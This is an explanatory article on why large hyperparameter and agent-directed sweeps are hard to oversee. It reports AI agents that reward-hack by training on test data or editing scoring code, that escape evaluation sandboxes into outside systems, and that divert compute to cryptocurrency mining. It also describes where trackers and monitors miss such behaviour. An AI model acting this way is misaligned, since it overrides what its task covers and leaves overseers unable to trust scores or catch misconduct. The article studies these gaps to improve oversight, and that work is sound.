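# Oversight gaps in large hyperparameter and architecture sweeps

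## What a sweep is and where agents come into it

In machine learning, a sweep is a batch of training or evaluation runs that differ in a few chosen settings. AI developers use sweeps to find the settings that produce the best model. Software launches and compares the runs, which can number in the thousands, and usually discards most of them before a person looks. This used to matter mainly for the quality of the results. It now also affects safety, because language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps using tools such as a command line. Some sweeps are made up of agent runs, and agents direct other sweeps. If an agent cheats on its task or breaks into another computer, someone has to be able to notice.

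### Hyperparameters, architectures and an 18-run example

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. At each step of training, the program takes a small group of examples, works out how the error changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The examples determine *g*, but somebody has to choose *η* before training starts, which makes it a hyperparameter. The batch size, which is the number of examples in each group, is another.

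A learning rate can be too low or too high. In a small worked example in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the lowest rate, 0.001, gives poor results, probably because 100 passes through the data are too few for such short steps. If the rate is too high, training can fail altogether, with the error growing instead of shrinking.

The architecture is the design of the network, including the number and type of its layers. A sweep can vary the number of layers just as it varies the learning rate.

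Suppose a team wants to know whether a deeper network does better on its task. It picks three depths (12, 18 and 24 layers) and three learning rates (0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002), and trains each of the nine combinations twice, for a total of 18 runs. The two runs of each combination use different random seeds, numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The sweep ranks the runs by a single number called the score, which here could be each run's error on examples kept out of training.

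The sweep varies the learning rate, even though the question is about depth, because the best rate generally depends on the architecture, as Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* explains. A comparison at one rate would favour whichever depth that rate suited. Google's guide calls depth the "scientific" hyperparameter in such an experiment and the learning rate a "nuisance" hyperparameter. Anything the team holds constant, such as the batch size, is "fixed", and the conclusion may not hold at other values of it. Repeating runs with different seeds shows how much results vary by chance. If the two 24-layer runs at the same learning rate differ by more than the gap between 18 and 24 layers, the sweep has not settled the question. Two seeds give only a weak check, and some teams use more. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), for example, reports three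 for every pair of learning rate and batch size.

A sweep doesn't need elaborate software. *Hyperparameter Sweeps*, a documentation page from the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, shows a sweep written as a plain Python loop that starts one run for each combination of settings and gives all the runs the same label.

The number of runs grows quickly, though. Adding one learning rate and trying every combination at five batch sizes would turn the 18 runs into 120. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) combined five learning rates with batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and six networks of 12 to 24 layers, and used a scheduling program to launch the runs. A full grid would have held 210 combinations for each amount of training data, but they skipped some to save compute. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language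 models over nearly a million hours of processor time.

Developers pay for sweeps because the results of small runs help them set up large ones. From their sweep, Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted a formula for the best learning rate, *η* = 1.79 *N*<sup>−0.713</sup> *D*<sup>0.307</sup>, where *N* is the number of weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, it gives about 0.0016; with ten times as many weights, the rate falls to about a fifth of that. A team can use such a formula to set up a model that is too expensive to sweep, but the predictions are rough. When Ajroldi and colleagues tested their own formulas on a larger model they had left out of the fit, the predicted learning rate missed the best one on the grid by 37% on average. Errors in the small runs' scores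 would also distort the formula, and therefore the settings chosen for the large model.

### Three cases

What can go wrong in a sweep depends on where an agent sits in it, if there is one at all.

An *ordinary sweep* involves no AI agent. A fixed program trains ordinary networks, as in the 18-run example. Weights & Biases (W&B), which makes a widely used experiment tracker, calls its launching program a "sweep agent", but this program is not a language model. According to W&B's *wandb agent*, it gets the next combination of settings from a server, starts a run with those settings, and repeats until the sweep ends or reaches a limit. It does only what its code specifies, but it can still waste a lot of money because some kinds of search go on forever unless the user stops them, as W&B's *Start sweep agents* warns.

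An ordinary sweep fails through bugs and misleading scores. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a sweep in which the evaluation code loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 runs were scored on a contaminated test set. Language models were directing that sweep, but the bug would have spoiled the scores without them. A search program can also settle on settings that do well only because the score is flawed. That is a measurement problem and belongs with the bugs, because nothing in the sweep took an action its task did not call for.

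In a *sweep over agents*, the model under training or test acts with tools inside each run. For example, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They varied the model, how much reasoning it was allowed, and the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Software spread the 21,730 runs across hundreds of virtual machines, and the runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars each. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs across 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

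The other form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. One training run can contain many thousands of attempts, each with a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. If the 18 runs of the example were reinforcement-learning runs with 10,000 attempts each, they would produce 180,000 transcripts.

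Ordinary bugs can still distort results when a sweep involves agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three errors in the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues built, and the maintainers reproduced all three. On another benchmark, correcting the scoring code moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A surprising score in a sweep over agents may therefore come from the agent or from the measuring code, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

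In an *agent-directed sweep*, a language model decides what to try, writes the code, launches the runs and reads the results. According to *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), the important difference from older automated search is that the agent can change arbitrary code, while a conventional program picks from a fixed list. In the 18-run example, a conventional program can choose a learning rate of 0.001 over 0.002. An agent could also rewrite the training script, swap the data, or edit the code that computes the score, unless somebody has locked those files.

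Leading laboratories already hand much of their experimental work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute also grew. Researchers now use agents much more to monitor runs, but people still set the priorities. OpenAI does not say how many of these experiments belonged to sweeps or how many an agent launched unprompted, so the figures don't show how common agent-directed sweeps are.

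A single project can combine both kinds of agent. *AgentJet* (2026) describes software in which agents investigate hyperparameters for reinforcement-learning runs that train agents.

### What counts as anomalous agentic behaviour

Anomalous agentic behaviour is an action by an agent outside the intended scope of its task. Three kinds matter most for sweeps.

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that the task's author did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that most instances are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark online and looked up a task's answer instead of solving it. Agents that train other models have more ways to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes an earlier experiment whose designers asked agents to improve a small language model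 on a given test. Some agents trained it on the test questions, and some downloaded a model that someone else had already improved.

Unauthorised access means reaching systems or people the task did not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got around the controls isolating them and entered Hugging Face's systems. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found agents acting against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

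Misuse of compute means using processor time for something other than the task. The clearest example comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which reports that a model diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning without being prompted to.

An ordinary sweep contains no agent, so it cannot produce reward hacking, unauthorised access or mining. A sweep over agents can produce all three, and the examples of unauthorised access and mining come from evaluation batches and reinforcement-learning runs of this kind. The published evidence on agent-directed sweeps is mostly of reward hacking. We can fairly safely infer that unauthorised access and mining could occur there too, because an agent that launches jobs on a cluster already has working credentials and a supply of processors. An agent in charge of a sweep could also do more damage than one confined to a single run,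 because it can alter the scoring code for every run at once.

"Intended scope" is hard to apply because people seldom write the whole scope down. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people, but it still judged the behaviour out of scope. An agent that crashes its browser or proposes a poor learning rate is within scope, because it is still trying to do its task.

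### Five places to notice a problem

The *score* might reveal a problem if it is implausibly good or if it jumps when nothing in the settings explains it. The *experiment tracker* stores each run's settings, scores and logs, so a person who opens it can see how a run reached its result. The *sandbox boundary* is the edge of the isolated environment that limits what a run's code can reach, and security software there can flag attempts to cross it. The *compute log*, kept by the scheduler (the software that assigns runs to machines), could show a job using resources in a way that does not fit its purpose. The *transcript*, which exists only where an agent is at work, lets a person or a monitor model (a language model that flags suspicious transcripts) follow what the agent did.

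These places are not interchangeable. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. Telling them apart requires the transcript. In the mining case, the first warning came from a firewall, and the training curves had shown no sign of the problem. Google cautions that even for ordinary networks, reducing a run to a single number can hide important details.

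*Rollout Cards* (2026) observes that papers about agents usually publish scores without the underlying transcripts. Once the transcripts are lost, nobody can re-examine the same runs to answer a new question.

A large sweep can also produce runs faster than one person can review them. At ten minutes a run, one person could review the 18-run sweep in three hours. The sweep that Li describes completed 10,469 runs in 27 days, which is about 388 a day, or one every 3.7 minutes. Reviewing them at the same rate would take about 1,745 hours, or roughly 44 40-hour weeks. To keep pace with the sweep, a laboratory would have needed about eight people reviewing runs eight hours a day, including weekends.

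Ten minutes may be too little when agents are involved. The 21,730 evaluation runs by Kapoor and colleagues produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, around 115,000 per run. Successive calls tend to repeat earlier text, so the transcripts are shorter, but many would still take a careful reader well over ten minutes.

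## How a sweep ranks, stops and records its runs

Sweep software can handle hundreds of runs a day because it reads very little from each one, usually just the settings and the score. It can use these to choose the next settings, end weak runs early and pick a winner. Experiment trackers store more, which people can review later. But unless somebody arranges to capture more, these records mostly describe how training went and contain little about what an agent did.

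### Choosing which settings to try

Grid search, the simplest method, runs every combination of the listed values, as in the 18-run example. The software uses the scores only at the end, to sort the runs.

Random search replaces the list with a range for each hyperparameter and draws settings from it at random. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that this usually finds good settings in fewer runs than a grid, because only a few hyperparameters matter much on a given problem. A nine-run grid over the learning rate and the batch size tests only three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. If each draw has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of settings, then *n* draws have a 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> chance of landing there at least once, which passes 95% at 59 runs.

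In a grid or random search, a person sets everything up before the first run starts, and the scores don't affect which settings the software tries. A flawed score can still put the wrong run at the top of the ranking.

Bayesian optimisation does let the scores steer. After each run, or each small group of runs, the software fits a statistical model to all the settings and scores so far. For any settings it has not tried, the model gives a predicted score *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. A common rule is to try the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, *f*. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement is

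(*μ* − *f*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *f*)/*σ*,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Take a sweep whose best accuracy so far is 0.80. One candidate has a predicted accuracy of 0.79 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has 0.77 with an uncertainty of 0.05. Their expected improvements are about 0.0008 and 0.0084. The software tries the second, although its predicted accuracy is lower, because the model knows less about it and it could turn out much better.

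Vizier, Google's hosted search service, uses Bayesian optimisation by default. According to Google Cloud, Vizier suggests settings but leaves the user to run them, and it continues until it reaches a set number of runs or someone interrupts it. A person chooses the ranges, the score and the limit, and can then leave the search unattended until it ends.

A search that uses earlier scores to choose new runs will do so even when the scores are flawed. In a sweep over agents, if a higher step limit gave the agents more chances to cheat, and cheating raised their scores, the software would launch more runs with high step limits. Reward hacking could then become more common as the sweep goes on, even though no agent has changed. This is a prediction from how the method works, not an observed case.

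*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google, applied a similar loop to the design of networks. It trained one network, the controller, to propose designs for others. Software trained each proposed network and measured its accuracy on images kept out of training, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller towards designs that did well. The search trained 12,800 networks for a single image-recognition dataset, 800 at a time. Later methods reduced the computation needed by sharing weights between candidate networks, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The controller could only choose from fixed options such as filter size, whereas a language-model agent can often change the code as well.

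### Ending weak runs early

Most runs in a large sweep are not worth finishing. Successive halving starts many runs, trains them all briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives those more training, and repeats. Despite the name, the software often keeps a third of the runs each time instead of half. With 729 runs, the rounds look like this, where one unit is the amount of training each run gets in the first round:

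| Round | Runs | Total training per run, in units | Runs that end after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 1 | 486 |
| 2 | 243 | 3 | 162 |
| 3 | 81 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 81 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 243 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 729 | (winner) |

After the first round, the software sorts the 729 runs by score, keeps the top 243 and ends the other 486, two thirds of the sweep. It reads nothing about the runs except their scores, and nobody has to approve the decision.

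If each surviving run continues from where it stopped, the whole sweep uses 3,645 units, while training all 729 runs to the end would use 531,441. If the winner trains for three days, each of the 486 runs eliminated first gets about six minutes. In ordinary training, those six minutes hardly matter apart from their expense. But an agent can make many tool calls in that time, and ending its run doesn't undo them.

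Early scores can be misleading, because a run with a low learning rate often looks poor at first and catches up later. Hyperband, an extension by Lisha Li and colleagues, deals with this by running several versions of successive halving with different starting points. With the same limit of 729 units per run, the most aggressive version is the one in the table, and the most cautious trains only seven runs, all to completion.

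ASHA, short for asynchronous successive halving algorithm, removes the wait between rounds. Whenever a machine becomes free, the software looks for a run in the best third of those that have reached the same stage so far, and trains it further. If there isn't one, it starts a new run. This keeps the machines busy, but the sweep no longer has a natural pause in which a person could review a completed round.

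In population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, a fixed number of runs train in parallel. At intervals, the software compares their scores and replaces a weak run's weights with a copy of a stronger run's. The weak run then continues with slightly different hyperparameters. The software therefore selects weights as well as hyperparameters.

This copying makes a model's history harder to follow. If the model in one reinforcement-learning run learns to cheat and scores well, the software will copy its weights into other runs, and those models will cheat too. To find out where the cheating began, a reviewer would need a record of every copy and the transcripts of the earlier runs, including any that later fell behind and had their weights replaced with another run's.

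People can watch the charts and stop the sweep while any of these methods is running, but none of the methods pauses for them to do so.

### What picking the best score does

Picking the highest of many scores selects for luck as well as good settings. Among 1,000 honest runs with normally distributed scores, the best lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores differed only by chance, a repeat of the winning run would on average score at the mean. If half the variance came from real differences between settings, the repeat would on average keep about half the winner's lead.

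Chance can explain a win in a small sweep too. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a 20-run sweep in which a classifier's score rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827. When Wong ran the starting configuration with five seeds, the average was 0.785, slightly above the winning score. Wong treats the gain only as evidence that the loop worked.

Now suppose 10 of the 1,000 runs contain reward hacking that adds 3 standard deviations to the score. The best of 10 ordinary runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the 10 hacked runs should be about 4.5 above it, well ahead of the best ordinary run at about 3.2. Hacked runs make up only 1% of the sweep but rank first about 97% of the time.

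Early stopping doesn't protect against this. If the hack already works in the first round of successive halving, a run that uses it has more than a 99% chance of finishing in the top third.

People tend to inspect winning runs, so they may well find a hack if it wins. In this example, a person who read the ten highest-scoring runs could expect to find about six of the ten hacks.

Reading the top runs is much less likely to catch behaviour that doesn't affect the score. If 10 of the 1,000 agents scan the local network partway through their task and then finish it normally, reading the ten highest-scoring runs would miss all of them about 90% of the time, which is no better than reading ten runs at random. The sweep discards nearly all of these runs, and nobody reads them. If the scan takes time the agent needed for the task, the agent's score falls and its run is even less likely to be in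 the top ten.

A modest hack can also escape notice. If cheating adds 1 standard deviation to a run's score instead of 3, the best of the 10 hacked runs averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the honest mean, and an honest run ranks first about 85% of the time. The inflated scores still go into any formula fitted to the whole sweep.

Real scores, however, may be correlated, and many have a ceiling, such as 100% for accuracy. A perfect score stands out when honest runs reach 60%, but barely when they reach 98%.

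One remedy is to test the winner again on data that the search never used. Shin (2026) added such a test to a project in which AI agents searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts, and argues that it helps separate robust improvements from ones that only suit the original sample. A fresh test should expose a lucky run, or one that memorised the old test questions. It won't help if an agent has altered the scoring code and that code also scores the new test.

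### What trackers store, and what sets off an alert

Anyone who wants to know more about a run than its score has to rely on what the software recorded, which nearly always includes settings and scores. Optuna, an open-source search library, records each run's settings, start and finish times, final score, any intermediate scores, and whether the run finished. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes a similar record for a Vizier run, and Vizier uses the intermediate measurements for early stopping. Ray's *A Guide To Callbacks & Metrics in Tune* explains that Ray Tune, which spreads sweeps over many machines, also fills in the machine's name and network address and the process number. These fields would help someone repeat a run or find the machine it used, but they don't describe what the run's code did there.

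Trackers keep more. According to Weights & Biases' *Overview*, W&B automatically logs hardware use and everything the program prints to the screen. The printed text could be very useful if the software around an agent prints each command, but many programs print only the progress of training. MLflow, another popular tracker, stores the scores, the settings, the trained model and details of the dataset once the user adds one line of code. It also records software versions and an identifier for the version of the code. But for models built with PyTorch, a common programming library, MLflow's automatic logging works only through an add-on called PyTorch Lightning, and it skips some settings that the user left at their defaults.

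It is less clear whether W&B saves a run's code by default. Its *Overview* tells users to turn on code saving if they want a record of the code version and any uncommitted changes, but another Weights & Biases page states that code logging is on by default and explains how to turn it off. A team that expects to reconstruct a run from its tracker should check its account's setting before the sweep starts.

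Some records keep more about the winning run than about the others. When MLflow logs a grid search in scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, it creates one parent record for the search and a child record for each combination of settings. The parent record includes the best trained model, while each child record has only its settings and test score. Anyone who later wants to examine the model from a losing combination would have to train it again.

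Network use appears only as a total. Weights & Biases (W&B) samples the hardware every 15 seconds and adds up the bytes that the machine has sent and received. MLflow does the same in megabytes every 10 seconds, but only after the user installs an extra package and switches the feature on, according to MLflow's *System Metrics*. The chart would rise by five megabytes whether an agent sent a five-megabyte file to an outside server or the run uploaded five megabytes of its own logs, and neither tracker stores the destination by default. W&B also counts the megabytes read from and written to disk but does not list the files, so a run that opened the test answers can look just like one that opened more training data.

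Recording an agent's tool calls requires a separate product or setting, which for Weights & Biases (W&B) is Weave. W&B's *Trace agent integrations* explains that users of coding agents such as Claude Code must install a plugin, while developers who build their own agents add a line to their program. Weave then records the conversation and each tool call, but it can miss steps that don't pass through a supported library. W&B's *Use Weave in your W&B runs* gives an example in which Weave records a function marked for tracking and ignores an unmarked one. For evaluations run in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, an add-on called Inspect WandB sends the model's outputs and tool calls to Weave.

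MLflow's *Tracing the Claude Agent SDK (Python)* covers Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. With tracing on, MLflow records the inputs and outputs of file edits, shell commands and web fetches, which is most of what a reviewer would want. However, it traces only one of the toolkit's two ways of calling the agent. A developer who used the other would get no trace, and might not notice until someone looked for it.

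If an agent writes a script and runs it, even a complete trace of tool calls shows the script and whatever it printed, but won't necessarily show which servers the script contacted or which files it opened.

Trackers can also send alerts, but somebody has to set them up. Weights & Biases describes two kinds for its tracker, W&B. For the first, the programmer adds a line to the training code that sends a message when a chosen condition holds. The second, called an automation, needs no change to the code. It can respond when a run starts, finishes or fails, or when a measurement crosses a threshold, changes sharply or lies unusually far from the average of other runs in the project. Ray Tune users can get a similar effect by writing a callback, a function that Ray calls every time a run reports a result.

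The last kind of automation could catch some reward hacking. The documentation's example is an alert for accuracy more than 2 standard deviations above average. In the 1,000-run sweep with 10 large hacks, that rule would flag about 8 hacks and 23 honest runs, which is few enough to read. Raising the threshold to 3 would leave about 5 hacks and one or two honest runs. In practice the alert would be less accurate, because W&B by default estimates what is normal from a window of only 30. It would also not catch the agents that scanned the network, because their scores were ordinary and the tracker recorded no scan.

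The training script determines which settings and scores the tracker receives, so an agent that can rewrite the script can change what gets recorded, deliberately or by accident. An overseer who can't rule that out needs a record from software that the agent doesn't control.

### The records of three agent-directed sweeps

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that goes further than most in running experiments without anyone reading the output. A language model plans an experiment, writes the code, launches the training and interprets the results. During training, the system monitors the run without using a language model. By default, a simple program checks every 15 minutes that the process still exists and the GPU is busy, and copies the last 50 lines of the log. Zhang calls this "zero-cost monitoring". The language model costs about $0.08 per 24-hour cycle on average,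 compared with an estimated $1.60 for a system that uses a model to check progress every five minutes.

The system ran for more than 30 days on four research projects and completed over 500 cycles. In one project it ran more than 200 experiments and improved the main measure by 52% over the starting point. A person gave it new instructions about once every three to five days. At two to four experiments per project per day, that is 6 to 20 experiments between instructions, although people may have looked at results without sending new instructions.

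Zhang's checks are good at finding crashes, but they would miss a run that trained on the test data, because its process would exist, its processor would be busy and its log would show a healthy score. Zhang argues that a language model has nothing useful to add while training follows a fixed schedule. That is reasonable for an ordinary network, but not for a run in which the model being trained uses tools, because the events worth noticing would happen during training.

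The safeguards in Zhang's system mostly keep it from breaking itself. Before each launch, the agent must try out the code for a couple of steps, which stopped 18% of planned experiments. Worker agents cannot overwrite three files that hold the project description, the memory and the system's current state, but this protection does not cover the scoring code. The memory keeps only the 15 most recent decisions, so after a few weeks it no longer contains the agent's reasons for its early choices.

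A much smaller sweep went wrong even though the agent did not misbehave. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a developer describes leaving an agent overnight to improve a training script. The agent could edit one file, and each experiment trained for five minutes. The version-control program Git kept changes that improved the score and reversed the rest. By morning the agent had made 40 runs, of which 9 were kept, 28 were discarded and 3 crashed. The score had improved by 5.9%.

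Runs 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, so the developer started reading the logs. A linter, a program that checks code for style and can rewrite it, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The agent checked the changes recorded in Git but never compared them with the file that ran. The developer puts the loss at about four hours of computing. Since 40 runs of five minutes each take only three hours and 20 minutes, that figure must either include the time between runs or be a loose estimate.

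The affected runs finished normally with plausible results. The clue was a long stretch without improvement, which can also happen when a search has no good ideas left to try. W&B's optional code saving might have helped, because it would have stored the difference if the linter changed the file after the agent committed it to Git, as the account suggests. The developer's solution is to check the file before every experiment, which takes three lines of code.

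Wong built that kind of check into a system for agent-directed experiments. A language model proposes one change at a time. Separate software, which Wong calls the control plane, checks that the change touches only permitted files, reads the score after training and decides whether to keep the change. It adds one entry to a ledger with the model's stated reason, a reference to the edit, the score and the decision. It also writes a marker file before each run. If the system crashes, the marker remains, and the control plane must record a failure before another run can begin.

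In a November 2026 version of the paper, Wong reports 1,445 runs on six tasks, from simple classifiers to the training of a small language model. The control plane kept 236 changes, discarded 662 that worked but brought no improvement, and recorded 547 failures, so every run has an entry. For comparison, Wong ran 50 experiments in a loop that logged only successes, and the 43 that failed left no entry. Wong picked two tasks with high failure rates for this comparison, so the fraction doesn't indicate how many runs a typical sweep would leave out. On one of the two tasks, all 30 runs failed, and the empty log gave no sign that the sweep had run.

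Wong calls a full set of entries "complete provenance", meaning that someone can trace each decision back through the score and the run to the original proposal. The 100% figure follows from the software's design, as Wong acknowledges. The software cannot move on to the next run without writing an entry, and it computes the five identifiers that define completeness from the run's own number. The identifiers show only that the software made an entry, not that the entry is accurate or explains anything.

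In one group in the study, all 120 runs failed. The ledger lists each failure, but Wong could not determine the cause. In a side experiment, the model kept changing the batch size in the training script, but the program took its batch size from somewhere else. The ledger therefore recorded edits that had no effect, much as Git recorded a learning rate that the linter had replaced.

The ledger did expose one serious mistake. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the editable files, and these hashes showed that several groups of runs had not started from the same script. Wong repeated all 15 affected groups. The scripts that launched the repeats also deleted the old ledgers. They could do this even though the ledgers were append-only, because the scripts ran outside the control plane.

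The study contains little evidence about how the system would handle an agent that tried to get around it. None of the 1,445 runs included an attempt to edit a forbidden file. Wong tested that safeguard separately with a single deliberate violation, which the control plane blocked before training began. The file check covers only the edit, and the ledger has no field for a run's network connections. Wong did not test whether such a ledger helps people find problems faster, and proposes that as the next study.

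## When a language-model agent runs the sweep

Most agent-directed sweeps follow the same loop. A language model reads the past results, proposes a change, edits the code, launches a run and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. The overnight run that a linter spoiled worked this way. So does Wong's system, except that separate software decides which changes to keep.

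### The autoresearch template

The usual starting point is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public project in which an agent improves a language model overnight on a single GPU. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model, its hyperparameters and the training procedure, all of which the agent may change. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

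Each run trains for five minutes, so the agent gets through about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Suppose the best score so far is 0.991. The agent adds two layers and gets 0.987, so it keeps the change. It then doubles a learning rate and gets 0.994, so it restores the previous version of the file. In the morning the person finds a log of the experiments and possibly a better model.

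Karpathy limits the agent to one file partly so that people can review its changes, and someone could read a hundred small edits in a morning. But the loop keeps running even if nobody reviews them. The instructions, as quoted by the software company Verdent, tell the agent not to stop and ask whether to continue, since the person "might be asleep". Karpathy also suggests starting the agent with all permissions disabled, which presumably means turning off the prompts that ask a person to approve commands. The rule against editing the scoring file is only an instruction, so an agent with ordinary access to the folder could break it.

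### What the agent can change

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared autoresearch with conventional search methods. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training file, including network depth and several learning rates, and gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time. Those 14 values fully describe a run if the method chooses only those settings, but if an agent edits the file, a full description requires the code itself. The paper reports how widely the other methods searched but gives no such measure for the code-editing agents, presumably because their runs share no fixed list of settings.

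The extra freedom brought little benefit in this test. The best conventional method lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, lowered it to 0.9770 by editing code. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a conventional program proposed every run and Opus could replace its numbers on 30% of them. The hybrid is also easier to oversee, because the language model only returns 14 numbers within set ranges and cannot change the code that computes the score. Newer models may be better at editing code, though, and teams often want an agent to try changes that nobody thought to list.

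A sweep is harder to review when the agent can edit the code. In the 18-run sweep over depth and learning rate, a person could read the training script once and know what every run does. In an agent-directed sweep, each run has its own version of the script, and any edit can introduce a problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies agents that can read and modify the program that scores them, notes that hacks in this setting are often programs with several steps. A reviewer who looks at one edit in isolation might not see how the steps fit together.

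One precaution is to keep the agent from scoring its own runs. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents write code and launch training runs without human intervention, but a separate evaluator measures the results. That should stop an agent from rewriting its score, but not from training on the test data if it can find them. Limiting the agent's freedom may also help. In early trials for *BAITBENCH*, agents were less likely to cheat when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and software that restricted what they could do. The researchers did not repeat those trials across many agents or runs.

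The agent may also write the report that people read in the morning, and some of these reports are candid. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Morgan Stanley in which agents write a short report after each run. In a search for currency-trading strategies, the two highest scores were based on only five trades per currency, and the agents warned readers in their reports not to rely on them. But readers get no such warning if an agent misses a problem or withholds it.

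### Runs that finish with the wrong score

Li's sweep of 10,469 runs shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Two language models, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked in parallel for 27 days with up to 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. In each cycle, a model received the 20 best configurations, a summary of recent choices and the last 10 failures, and wrote three to five new configurations. A conventional program expanded promising ones into small sweeps, which brought the average to about 25 candidates per cycle. Other software removed near-duplicates and queued the rest. About a quarter of the 42,042 candidates ran to completion.

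Li examined whether the agents were exploring architectures or merely tuning hyperparameters. In the runs after the last bug fix, differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, and hyperparameters for the other 6%. Architecture's share of the variance depends on which designs the agents tried and how often, so it does not measure how much of the improvement came from architecture. One family of designs never scored above 0.556, while the best reached 0.9245, and including such weak designs raises architecture's share. When Li took the same number of runs from each architecture, that share fell to 50%.

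Much of the improvement came from people fixing the software. The best score rose from 0.848 before the first of four bug fixes to 0.9245 after the last, two days later, with a jump at each fix. The agents also contributed, reaching a best score of 0.985 after 50 runs with the bugs fixed, against 0.965 for randomly chosen designs. Li does not explain how these scores can exceed the study's reported best of 0.9245.

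The bugs lasted because they didn't crash any runs. The agents could request a particular loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces, and the training code would ignore the request without reporting an error. The agents saw the configuration they had requested and a plausible score, and couldn't tell that the score came from a different configuration. Li estimates that silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 runs before people found them. The system could repair some faults by itself, but only after a run crashed, when it asked a language model to diagnose the crash and patch the code. Of its 64 attempts, 52 worked the first time.

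Li describes no check on the agents' conduct, and the records would make it hard to do one afterwards. Only 1,337 of the completed runs have fully readable configurations. The logging also changed partway through, so 78% of the runs lack a reliable record of which model proposed them. If one of the two models had been gaming the score, an investigator often couldn't have told which.

In AlphaLab, the Morgan Stanley system, a user supplies a dataset and a goal, and language-model agents then write the evaluation code, review it, and carry out up to 50 runs. Another language-model agent, the Supervisor, steps in when more than 40% of recent runs have failed. It reads the error logs, looks for a common cause, and adds advice to a file that every agent reads. In one case the agents had misunderstood how a program would call their code. The Supervisor added a note, and within three runs the failure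 rate fell from 45% to under 10%.

In another case, an agent repairing one run introduced an indentation error into a program that all the runs shared, and every later run crashed at launch. The Supervisor found the faulty line only after the affected runs had used up the rest of the budget. The error was accidental, and the crashes made it obvious. But an agent with the same access could have changed how the program handled the scores, and the runs would have finished normally.

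In one AlphaLab campaign, the smaller model GPT-5.1-mini had to train language models and measure their error in bits per byte. Training code usually reports error per token in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. To convert it, a program multiplies by log<sub>2</sub>(*e*), about 1.44, and divides by the average number of bytes per token. An error of 3 nats with four bytes per token is therefore about 1.08 bits per byte. GPT-5.1-mini never got this conversion right. Its scores across 33 runs ranged from zero to infinity, so none of the results were usable. The model recorded the problem in the campaign's shared notes only after it had spent the budget.

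As Hogan and colleagues define it, the Supervisor's trigger counts failed runs, so it does not count runs that finish with nonsensical scores. A one-line check for impossible values would probably have stopped this campaign after a run or two. Wrong scores that look plausible are harder to screen out. In a campaign to forecast electricity use, several runs had suspiciously small forecast errors, probably because information from the test period had leaked into the inputs. AlphaLab flagged these results in its progress reports but did not exclude them.

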